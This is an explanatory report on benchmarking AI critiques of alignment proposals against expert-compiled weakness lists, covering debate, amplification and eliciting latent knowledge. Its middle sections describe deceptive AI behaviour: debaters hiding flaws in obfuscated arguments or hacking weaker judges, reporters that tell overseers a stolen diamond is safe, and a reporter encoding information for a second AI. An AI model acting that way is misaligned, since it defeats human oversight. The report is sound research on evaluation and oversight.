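# Scoring AI-written critiques of alignment proposals against weaknesses experts have identified

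## The task and the reason for scoring it

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. Much of this work exists only as written proposals for training or supervising such systems. Language models can read and criticize these proposals, and one way to judge their criticism is to compare it with the flaws experts have already found. The model reads a proposal and writes a critique, then a judge (a person or another model) checks how much of the experts' list the critique covers.

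A *proposal* here means a written scheme for making an AI system safe or overseeable, fixed to one dated version. A *critique* is the whole text a model writes against it. Most critiques contain several *objections*, each a separable claim that something in the proposal fails. A *weakness* is a flaw in the proposal, whether or not anyone has pointed it out. The *reference list* contains the weaknesses experts have identified in the proposal and serves as the answer key.

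Suppose a company proposes that a small, trusted model read every email a stronger model drafts and hold back the harmful ones. Experts have listed two weaknesses: the stronger model can spread a harmful plan over many innocent-looking emails, and the small model cannot read attachments. A critique of the proposal raises two objections. The first is that a plan cut into ten pieces would get through, which matches the first listed weakness in different words. The second is that if the company trains the stronger model on which emails went out, it will learn the phrasings that the small model lets through, which neither listed weakness covers. The critique recovers one of the two weaknesses, but its second objection, which may well be the best part of the critique, gets no credit unless the scoring has a rule for objections that aren't on the experts' list.

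No benchmark published by early October 2026 appears to score critiques of alignment proposals in this way. The evidence has to come from related work, mainly expert-rated collections of conceptual arguments and AI systems that review scientific papers, and some of it may not apply to critiques of alignment proposals.

### Debate, amplification and eliciting latent knowledge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI agents by having them argue against each other in front of a human. Both agents see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the human picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. If the question is where to go on vacation, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The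 human sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that two strong opponents will have picked an informative one. In the paper's analogy with complexity theory, perfect play lets a judge with limited computing power settle far harder questions than it could by checking answers alone (the class PSPACE rather than NP). The proposal depends on the claim that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

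In amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in the same year, a person breaks a question that is too hard to answer alone into smaller ones, gives those to copies of a model and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate what the person and the copies produced together, and use it as the helper in the next round. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the two steps separately, as decomposition and distillation, among the ways of extending people's ability to evaluate AI work.

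Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in 2021. Imagine a model that predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The model's internal state may contain information that the picture leaves out, such as the fact that a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The aim is to train the model so that its answer to "Is the diamond still there?" reflects that information and not just the picture. The proposals that can be critiqued are particular training strategies for doing this.

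### Why these proposals are hard to check

Nobody can yet run the decisive test on any of the three. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they rely mainly on a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In what he calls normal science, they judge fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good or an interpretation fits the rest of the data, but experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof keep their opinions in check. Conceptual research lacks these checks. People think about it, argue and come to a view, and no answer turns up in time to correct them. The label depends on which checks are available, not on how much thinking the work took. Carlsmith doesn't count relativity, though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because predictions and mathematics could test it.

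Conceptual alignment research is alignment work that relies on argument because neither experiment nor proof can settle its questions. Carlsmith counts the early papers on debate, amplification and ELK as examples. He also includes the "developing and critiquing" of alignment approaches that nobody can test yet, so a critique usually belongs to the same category as the proposal it addresses.

As models improve, it becomes possible to test ideas that people could previously only argue about. Even the original debate paper reported a small experiment, in which two agents argued over an image of a handwritten digit before a classifier that saw only six pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the experiment only covered digits, and people still argue about whether debate would help a person judge a safety plan for a system smarter than any human.

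People have a poor record at settling such arguments. Carlsmith points out that disagreement persists far more in philosophy, politics and futurism than in the empirical sciences. Philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, even where they disagree on the answers, but he finds the remaining disagreement large enough to worry about. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues are more hopeful. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), they hold that evaluating an argument is easier than evaluating a bottom-line conclusion, and easier still when the argument comes with its context. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being, is that it struggles with infinite quantities of well-being. This objection is sensible against a bare statement of the view but nearly irrelevant against a version limited to finite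 cases, and a reader can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

To score critiques, a judge has to be able to tell whether an objection to a proposal such as debate is valid without first settling whether the proposal would work.

### Why developers want the evidence

This is worth measuring in practice because AI developers may hand much of alignment research over to AI systems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Physicists have made many bad judgements too, such as the widespread nineteenth-century belief in an aether that carried light waves, but later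 experiments corrected them. In alignment the correction may come too late, because an over-optimistic safety assessment can lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

If developers train a model on human approval, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. Models that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each suggesting that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rest on the same false assumption about how models behave, they fail together, even though they look reassuring when read as independent evidence. An AI critic that could spot the shared assumption would be very valuable, but it would be dangerous to trust one that only sounded able to. The critic may also share the blind spots of the system whose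 work it reviews.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the extreme case in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors. To be trusted with this, the systems must be competent at messy, conceptually confusing work that people cannot check well. Ordinary commercial development may not produce that competence soon enough, because companies mostly improve what they can verify quickly. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied automated alignment research in August 2026, it chose easier problems, such as deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks, for which public benchmarks already exist. It contrasted these with hard-to-supervise problems such as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

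### Cheap proxies and the human answer

In an essay on how a developer could test for a skill whose products it can't check, Redwood Research assumes that other methods have already ruled out models that deliberately game their tests. It separates behavioural tests by how much time and effort they take. A thorough test might have AI systems carry out a long research project and people examine the result, but in conceptual work the examination alone could take many months or years. Redwood therefore suggests iterating mostly against worse tests that take less time and effort, and returning to the more demanding ones from time to time.

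A developer can use an easy-to-run proxy to tell whether a change to training helped, as long as the proxy's score rises when the underlying ability does. The score doesn't have to measure how good a model is in absolute terms, but the developer still needs the better test to learn whether a model has crossed some threshold.

One of the proxies the essay mentions works much like a reference list. A model attempts a hard, open-ended task, and another AI judges how similar its answer is to a human's. Redwood Research calls this a flawed target because the best answer might differ from the human's best guess, and because optimising for similarity to that guess might cause problems more generally. It worries more about using such proxies to measure alignment than capability, because optimising for an alignment proxy is more likely to make behaviour actively worse. It would still use them so that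 iteration takes fewer resources, while watching for overfitting.

A reference list is in effect a human answer split into separate points. Splitting it helps because a critique need not resemble the experts' prose and gets credit for finding part of what they found. But the list still includes only weaknesses the experts found. If a new version of a model recovers more weaknesses than the old one on the same twenty proposals, the developer has learned something about the change between versions, but much less about whether to trust either of them with a proposal that no expert has examined.

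A better test is also not always available. Redwood Research concedes that in philosophy and similar fields no amount of extra effort produces a highly accurate answer, so a developer who keeps iterating against human judgement may end up with a model that approximates human judgement, errors included. It proposes checking for this by selecting methods under weaker oversight and then measuring how much their scores drop under stronger oversight. With reference lists, a developer could tune a model against a list that two researchers drew up in an afternoon, then score it again on one that a larger group compiled over weeks. A big drop would suggest that the tuning had fitted the model to the gaps in the quick list.

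### Matching, rating and helping

List matching is one of three ways to grade a critique, and researchers already use it on AI-written peer reviews. In *Beyond Rating*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured, among other things, what share of the human reviewers' arguments about weaknesses an AI review recovered. This recall correlated strongly with how accurately the AI systems rated papers, which is some evidence that it measures more than skill at imitation. *DIAGPaper* (2026) used similar measures but warned that the weaknesses human reviewers write down are often unreliable because of bias, missing evidence, limited expertise or haste.

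The most similar recent benchmark has a cleaner answer key because its makers planted the flaws. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) takes experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and makes a copy of each with one methodological flaw added. A model sees both designs and must pick the sounder one in both presentation orders. Opus 5, an Anthropic model, did so on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. For pairs where a model picked correctly in only one order, a side check used another model to compare the first model's stated reasons with a hidden description of the planted flaw, which served as a reference list with one entry. The more capable models had caught the flaw in over 86% of these cases, so a correct pick sometimes came with a wrong or incomplete reason. The benchmark covers only experiment designs, which are much easier to check than a proposal like debate.

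The alternative is to rate quality directly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe a version where one model writes a new argument against a text and a second model rates it, using a rubric and several expert-rated arguments against the same text as examples. They report that the ratings are fairly accurate, though their index does not yet include this measure. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the rater less guidance. It asks Claude Opus 4.5 to act as an expert critic of alignment experiment plans and give a numeric score based on its "general research taste and expertise". Direct rating can reward an objection that nobody has made before, but it depends entirely on the rater's judgement of a conceptual question, and developers have no settled way to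 check that judgement.

Another way to evaluate a critique is to test whether it helps the person using it. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them unaided, and seeing whether AI assistance lets those people catch them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test with tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, so that the expert's verdict shows whether the non-expert improved. Such tests come closest to what a developer wants from an AI critic. But they are slow, and a reader who has learned where the flaw is can't be tested on the same text again. They also need an answer key, since somebody has to know about the flaw to tell whether the reader found it.

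Matching critiques to a list of known weaknesses takes less work than these alternatives and is easier to repeat. Experts list the weaknesses once. After that, scoring another model only requires a judge to read its critiques, and different laboratories can run the same test a year apart with the same proposals and the same list. Judging is also usually easier, because the judge only has to decide whether two sentences describe the same flaw, not whether the flaw is real.

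However, the score can penalize critiques that find new weaknesses. In the email example, a critique that gives the two listed weaknesses scores higher than one that gives a single listed weakness and the unlisted point about training, even if the unlisted point is the one that would make the scheme fail. Plain list matching gives zero to any unlisted objection, whether it is brilliant or silly. A developer who trained a model on such a score would be teaching it to repeat what the field already says about its own proposals, although the reason for wanting AI critics was to find what the field has missed.

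## Building the list of expert-identified weaknesses

Scoring a critique requires a list of the weaknesses experts have already found in the proposal. For debate, amplification and ELK, these weaknesses are described across papers, blog posts, forum replies and the results of a prize competition, none of which were written to serve as an answer key. Often the people who described a flaw had designed the proposal themselves, and sometimes they published a fix alongside it. Whoever compiles the list has to decide which remarks describe a real weakness, how much of the reasoning to keep, and whether related remarks count as one weakness or several.

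### Debate

The best-documented weakness of debate is the obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano describe it in *Debate update* (2020). They were trying to make debate work, and ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems, but couldn't stop dishonest debaters from often being able to build obfuscated arguments.

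Their simplest illustration is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater cites a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that there are no such factors and splits the claim in two: there is no factor below some number X, and there is none above it. At least one of these must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and nobody has an efficient way to find out. If he guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen half in the same way, and almost every step the judge looks at will be true. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying that it must contain a mistake that he can't locate.

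Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been studying, and could build obfuscated arguments for all of them. To build one, the debater starts from the answer he must defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it implies his answer, then defends each of those two statements in the same way. Two rounds of this leave four statements, and ten would leave 1,024. In their formal-logic version, exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

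A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. When Barnes and Christiano began to write out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, each had about 30 steps before it was half finished, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. In the original paper, an analogy with complexity theory suggested that debate could answer questions in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only answers to questions in MA, a class similar to NP in which the checker may use random numbers. This means debate works for arguments that the debaters could have searched for errors anyway, and for arguments that still hold despite a few errors.

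A second weakness is that the judge may prefer a false answer because the case for it sounds better. The original proposal assumes that a lie is easier to refute than to tell, but a refutation only helps if the judge recognises it as one. Barnes and Christiano saw several versions of this problem. Some debaters avoided precise answers and steered away from the weak part of their case. Others made claims that were each correct but misleading together, or used an ambiguous word early and settled its meaning later, when they knew which meaning would help. The remedy for this last trick is to save a copy of the AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy can't tailor its answer because it has no information about which part of the argument is now under discussion.

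Training experiments suggest that the general problem remains. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews work in which debaters trained against a weaker model as judge became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to hack the judge, winning by exploiting its mistakes. The review treats this as an open problem, although theoretical work suggests that a jury of varied judges might help. The paper's title indicates that people and weaker models respond differently to debate, so an entry that reads only "judges can be fooled" would not distinguish a risk to human oversight from a problem with one way of training models.

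Two later protocols respond to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one of them, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. The debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, instead of breaking a claim into ever smaller parts, and an honest debater with realistic computing power can then always win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) explains that a model writing software under this protocol would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version a person could judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even where the AI's own computation was short.

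Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, still has the prover, Alice, split her claim into subclaims, but it gives her opponent an easier job. The estimator, Bob, only has to give a probability that each subclaim is true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. She earns a reward if Bob's next estimates are inconsistent with his last ones in the direction she predicted. In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

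Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 20 parts, and neither she nor Bob knows which part is false. Bob can give each part a 5% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true part, so Bob will be off by only five percentage points. If she obfuscates again, he will be off by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Since Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, hiding the flaw from both of them gets her almost no reward.

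In exchange, the protocol has a new weakness, which is that Bob can also defeat a correct argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its parts. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable: if the probabilities of the subclaims change by less than some small amount ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ρ times ε, where ρ is less than one (the main theorem uses one half). A proof with 50 necessary steps is far from stable, because if Bob lowers each step from certainty to 99%, the conclusion falls to about 61%. The protocol can therefore reject sound arguments that are unstable, but an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average, whether or not her argument is stable. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety.

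They admit an exception. One way to make an argument stable is to collect many pieces of evidence for each claim and combine them by voting. This is safe only if the evidence is independent, which the protocol doesn't check. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs that strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and experiments would have to show whether ordinary training would find such a strategy.

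Experts are still identifying weaknesses in debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, which appeared in September 2026, argues that debaters who are honest and stick to their task may still disclose unwanted information through the transcript. A list compiled that August would have missed this weakness.

### Amplification

The weaknesses of amplification are easier to see if you picture it as a tree. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described each round of training as adding a level, until a single model stands in for a huge tree of people, each doing one small task. The tree will produce good answers only if hard thinking can be divided into small tasks and mistakes lower down don't spoil the result at the top.

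Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned both conditions in 2018, in challenges he published with Christiano's replies. He argued that a large group can understand something that none of its members understands, and that the members' good intentions then guarantee little about what the group does. He also doubted that small errors in the imitation would stay small once developers built many copies on top of each other. Christiano accepted that these were real difficulties, but the two disagreed about how hard they would be to overcome.

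Christiano's later work with Barnes gives some support to the first doubt. They distinguish two ways of knowing something, by reasoning through the steps and by learning patterns from many examples. An experienced physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable, in a reasonable time, to write an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson could check at every step. Sometimes she is confident because she has solved many such problems and one approach feels cleaner. Amplification can pass on what she can spell out, but it has no obvious way to pass on the rest. Barnes and Christiano still thought it plausible that much of what a model knows could be supported by a long argument that people could follow step by step, so they hadn't abandoned decomposition. But they no longer hoped that debaters could reliably find the flaws in such an argument when it was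 very large.

In a reply to a question about her post with Christiano, Barnes also described how obfuscated arguments would look in amplification. The person splits a question into parts, some of which are too hard for the model, but the model answers them anyway. From the top of the tree, a bad split that leads to a wrong answer can look the same as a good split that leads to the right one, and the only sure way to tell them apart is to expand the whole tree.

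How far errors compound depends on the shape of the argument. If an answer needs 1,000 subquestions to come out right, and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently, the whole answer is right only about 37% of the time. If the subquestions instead provide many separate reasons for the same conclusion, a few mistakes will hardly matter. An entry that says "errors compound in amplification" should therefore add that this happens when the answer depends on most of the steps. A critique that claims errors always compound overstates the weakness.

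### Eliciting latent knowledge

Compiling the list takes much less work for ELK, because the report that set out the problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), already pairs each proposed strategy with a way for it to fail. The report describes the method used at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train a *reporter*, the part of the model that answers questions about what the predictor knows. The breaker describes a situation in which training would produce a reporter that gives bad answers. If the builder can show that the situation is implausible, the breaker tries another one. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

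The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely, but the bad answer has to be a clear failure. The model must understand the question, have the information to answer it correctly, and still give an unambiguously wrong answer. The vault example meets this standard. If the model predicts that someone will replace the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera, it has the information to say that the diamond is gone.

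The first strategy in the report is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. The developer lets a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and trains the reporter on people's answers about what happened. The developer hopes the reporter will also answer honestly when a much stronger AI operates the vault.

For the counterexample, the breaker supposes that the predictor represents the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depends on which, and that people use a different network. The builder wants a reporter that looks up what the predictor's network implies about the diamond and translates it into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call this the *direct translator*. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which takes the predicted video and answers with what a person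 watching it would conclude. The two agree on every training question, because people could see what happened in those cases, so nothing in training favours the direct translator. If the stronger AI then tampers with the camera in a way that no person would notice, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it copies those mistakes.

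Another strategy, later in the report, uses the order of the predictor's computations. A human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, while a direct translator can often use earlier results. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond, and is long gone when the screen rips. The predictor computes that the diamond is missing before it computes whether a viewer will see the rip. So the builder penalises the reporter for relying on results the predictor computes late. The builder also penalises the reporter's own computation, because the reporter could otherwise read the earliest inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

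The breaker answers with a more careful robber. He first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At that point the predictor hasn't determined whether he will take the diamond, but it has already determined that the viewer will believe the diamond is there. A reporter can do less computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty can favour a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will say the diamond is safe even when the robber steals it.

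Christiano and colleagues also apply the method to debate and amplification. They generously assume that both work and produce AI assistants that honestly teach people whatever they can. Even so, ordinary training might give the predictor knowledge much more efficiently than any process that people can follow. A reporter that imitates the best-informed human would then still miss tampering that relies on knowledge only the predictor has. This weakness belongs on the list for a proposal to solve ELK with debate, but not for one that claims only that debate helps people judge answers.

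In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of so far, and in early 2022 it offered money for better ones. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples ARC had listed by then. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. *ELK prize results* (2022) sorts about 90% of the submissions into families and gives the counterexamples to each family.

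One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. A truthful description of the vault ought to help. However, the reporter could cheat by wording its answers in a code that the second AI learns to read. ARC considered this so easy that proposals vulnerable to it received at most an honourable mention. Other entrants countered this by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that hides its code in facts that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It considered this a substantive extra assumption about the world and gave those proposals prizes.

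Another family of proposals relied on continuity. If a robber raises his fake screen a little faster on each attempt, at some point it goes up between two frames and the viewer doesn't see it happen. The human simulator's answer then flips from one attempt to the next, although the world has barely changed. The entrant therefore proposed penalising sudden jumps in a reporter's answers. ARC replied that the predictor might store its information as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would then be a tiny change in the predictor that greatly alters what the sentence describes, so an honest reporter's answers would be the ones that jump.

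### What an entry records

An entry needs enough detail for a judge who has never read the sources to recognise the same weakness when it is worded differently. A name such as "obfuscated arguments" is not enough. The table shows three completed entries.

| Field | Debate: obfuscated arguments | Amplification: unanswerable subquestions | ELK: belief settled before fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The 2018 proposal | The 2018 proposal | The penalty on late results in the 2021 report |
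| Step that fails | The honest debater exposes the error in a false argument | The person splits a question into parts the model can answer | The penalty makes honest reporting cheaper than imitating a viewer |
| Mechanism | One false step among many, which neither debater can locate | Some parts are beyond the model, and the tree looks sound from above | The predictor can settle what a viewer will believe before it settles what happens |
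| Consequence | The judge may reward a false answer | The next model learns to imitate wrong answers | The reporter says the diamond is safe when it isn't |
| Assumptions | Debaters have limited computing power, and a few errors sink the argument | Nobody can afford to unpack the whole tree | Further computation is costly, and the shortcut sometimes helps in training |
| Severity | Restricts debate to small or robust arguments | Probably a similar restriction | Defeats this strategy in the worst case, with unknown likelihood |
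| Status | Seen in human debates, partly repaired in 2025 | Argued by analogy with debate, extent disputed | Argued on paper, no repair for this strategy in the report |

The mechanism is the main thing that distinguishes one weakness from another. "The reporter might lie" describes the consequence for nearly every strategy in the ELK report, so only the mechanism separates the counterexample about the careful robber from the one about easy training questions. The assumptions matter too, because a critique can get the mechanism right and still be wrong about when it applies. For example, the objection that any long debate will end in confusion overlooks long arguments that hold up despite a few errors.

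Severity is the field that experts are least able to fill in. Christiano and colleagues tentatively named two key difficulties in ELK: matching the predictor's concepts with human ones, and coping with a predictor that has learned to run its own optimisation process. They couldn't say whether the first made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. Anyone compiling the list who turned that remark into a single number would be inventing most of it. It would be better to record what the experts said about severity and let the people who design the score choose the weights.

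Whether an objection is valid depends on which version of the proposal it addresses. A critic of debate as the 2018 paper describes it can fairly say that a dishonest debater may dodge questions. The 2020 rules require both sides to state explicit claims and send one disputed claim to the next round, so the same objection is out of date unless the critic explains how the debater gets around those rules. Proofs change between versions too. In a footnote to the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. An objection based on that error would be valid only against the preprint, not the paper that replaced it.

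Status should record what kind of support a weakness has, because "proven" can mean very different things. Barnes and Christiano watched people build obfuscated arguments, which shows that such arguments are possible but doesn't prove that trained models will use them. ARC's counterexamples only have to be possible, and no one had seen the careful robber's reporter in a real model when the report came out. "Repaired" also needs qualifying. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscation in theory, under certain conditions, and in a protocol that differs from the original. The list for the 2018 version should therefore keep its obfuscation entry, with a note about the later repair, and the list for the 2025 protocol should have an entry on stability instead.

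### One broad entry or three narrow ones

A compiler can write the same flaw as one entry or several, and this changes the score even when the critique stays the same. A list for debate might have one entry for obfuscated arguments and one for persuasive falsehoods. A critique that says "a debater can bury an error in a long argument where the opponent can't find it" recovers one entry out of two. Another compiler might split obfuscated arguments into three entries: that neither debater can find the false step, that the judge can't tell the argument from a long honest one, and that the honest debater may have good reason to be suspicious but no way to convey it to the judge. The same critique then recovers one entry out of four.

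One way to decide whether flaws need separate entries is to ask whether someone could fix one without fixing the others. By this test, the three entries on obfuscation should be one. Each describes a condition the dishonest debater needs in order to win, so removing any one of them would solve the problem. For example, if the judge could tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, it would no longer matter that the debaters can't find the error. All three conditions belong in the mechanism field of a single entry, as steps in the same mechanism.

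The entry on persuasive falsehoods, by contrast, is better split into three, because fixing one of the problems it covers leaves the other two in place. Barnes and Christiano dealt with evasive debaters by making both sides commit to explicit claims. Correct claims could still mislead when taken together, so Barnes and Christiano also let the debaters argue over whether the claims support the answer. They used cross-examination to deal with ambiguous words. A critique that raises only one of these problems has missed the other two.

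The test doesn't settle every case. ARC received several proposals that penalised the reporter for looking at too many parts of the predictor. The counterexample was close to the one about the careful robber, because a small part of the predictor can sometimes be enough to tell what a viewer will believe but not what is true. ARC called the two counterexamples technically different but identical in structure, and was unsure whether proposals that failed in this way deserved a prize. In most cases it didn't have to decide, because the proposals contained other ideas that called for a more complicated counterexample. Someone compiling a list who faces the same problem can record both versions separately under a shared heading. If they later change how they count the two, nobody has to judge the critiques again.

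### Weaknesses the authors concede

Researchers often acknowledge some of the flaws in their own proposals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their introduction that the stability requirement is a primary limitation of their work. A model that reads the paper and objects that "the protocol only works for stable arguments" is repeating what the paper says. The reference list should include stability, but plain matching will then give the model full credit for this objection.

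A critique arguably deserves some credit for repeating a weakness that the paper itself concedes. A developer who asks for a critique wants to hear about the most serious problems, and a review of prover-estimator debate that left out stability would be a poor one. But critiques are usually scored to learn whether a model can find flaws, and copying a concession is no evidence of that. The simplest solution is to mark each conceded entry, note where the concession appears, and report the score with and without those entries.

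Credit for a weakness that a proposal's author has conceded should depend on whether the model was shown the concession. Christiano helped to invent debate and to describe obfuscated arguments, so in a sense the proposal's own author has conceded that weakness. But he did so two years later in a different document, and a model that sees only the 2018 paper has to work out the objection for itself (or remember it from training), so it should earn full credit for raising it. The ELK report, by contrast, prints nearly every strategy next to its counterexample. Anyone using it as a test should show the model only the strategy and keep the counterexample as the answer key.

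A critique can also build on a paper's concession. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the voting method needs independent evidence and that the protocol doesn't check for independence. A critic might add that evidence produced entirely by one model is probably not independent, for the same reason that Bowkis and colleagues' ten reassuring papers could all fail together. This objection should earn credit that a restatement of the condition doesn't, because it gives a specific situation in which the condition would fail and a developer could act on it.

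### Critique contests

Most of the weaknesses above come from a few specialists who wrote about their own proposals or those of close colleagues. AI-Plans.com has tried to get criticism from a wider group by running contests with prizes for critiques of alignment plans. Its founder, Kabir Kumar, reported that participants in one contest submitted and refined more than 40 critiques, which the organisers cut to 11 finalists. The judges at that stage included Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, Aishwarya G, who facilitated a governance course for BlueDot Impact, and some independent alignment researchers, and Kumar was still looking for more judges.

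The five judges of the December 2023 contest were Park, Ramana Kumar, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Nate Soares and one anonymous judge. They read the critiques without the authors' names, and most of them scored accuracy and communication separately out of ten. The plans under review included Constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on feedback that another model gives based on written principles, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supplies the training labels for a stronger one.

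One entrant objected to weak-to-strong generalisation because honesty and flattery look the same wherever the supervisor can check the answer, so training could produce either. This is ARC's human simulator problem applied to a different proposal. The anonymous judge's answer to worries of this kind was that the stronger model in the published experiments didn't simply copy the weaker one's errors. An exchange like this provides most of a list entry, including the reason to mark it as disputed.

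Someone with expertise has to confirm the objections in the contest critiques before adding them to a reference list. Many of the critiques mix their objections with praise, summary and open questions, and the judges thought some of the claims were wrong. The judges also disagreed with each other, once giving the same critique marks as far apart as 2 and 9. A second use for the critiques is to score them against a finished list, as examples of human work to compare with a model's result.

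The judges' comments may be more useful than the critiques. Soares marked one entry down because it missed what he considered the key objections to the plan, so he was in effect scoring it against a reference list that he hadn't written out. Organisers of a future contest could ask each judge to write down a plan's main weaknesses before reading any of the entries. This would take each judge perhaps an hour and produce several expert lists for the same proposal.

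## Deciding whether an objection states a listed weakness

A critique will almost never describe a flaw in the experts' words, so the judge needs a rule for how closely an objection must match a listed weakness. The fields of a list entry suggest four levels of agreement: the topic, the step of the proposal that fails, the mechanism that makes it fail, and the consequence. Each level requires the ones before it, so an objection with the right consequence but the wrong mechanism doesn't reach the fourth level.

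### Four objections to debate

The table applies the levels to the entry on obfuscated arguments, in which a false argument contains an error that neither debater can locate.

| Objection | Highest level reached | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| "The judge might be fooled." | Same topic | None |
| "The honest debater may fail to expose the error in a false argument." | Same failing step | Half, in a secondary score |
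| "A debater can build a false argument out of so many steps that neither side can find the wrong one." | Same mechanism | Full |
| "A debater can build a false argument out of so many steps that neither side can find the wrong one. The honest debater then has nothing to point to, and the judge may reward the false answer." | Same consequence | Full |

The first objection nearly repeats the consequence described in the entry, but most weaknesses of debate end with the judge being fooled. A grader who gave the objection credit for obfuscated arguments would have equal reason to give it credit for the entries on evasive debaters, ambiguous words and misleading combinations of true claims.

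The second objection identifies the right step but doesn't explain why the honest debater fails. He might be less skilled than his opponent, run out of turns or lack access to the evidence. A developer who read only this sentence might train the debaters for longer or give them more turns, but neither change would help if nobody can find the error.

Full credit should begin with the third objection, because a developer can learn from the mechanism what to change. For example, prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscation by no longer asking the opponent to find the false step. A developer could get that idea from the third objection, but probably not from the second.

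The fourth objection is more complete because it states the consequence, but requiring that for full credit would mostly penalize short objections. Anyone who knows the rules of debate can work out what happens when the honest side can't locate the error. A stated consequence should count against an objection only if it changes the objection's point. If the third objection ended with "so debates will take too long to be practical", it would be about the length of debates, and it should get half credit at most.

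A score can change a great deal depending on how closely an objection must match a listed weakness. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the human reviewers' points when they only had to criticise the same part of the paper, but 46.3% when they had to make the same criticism.

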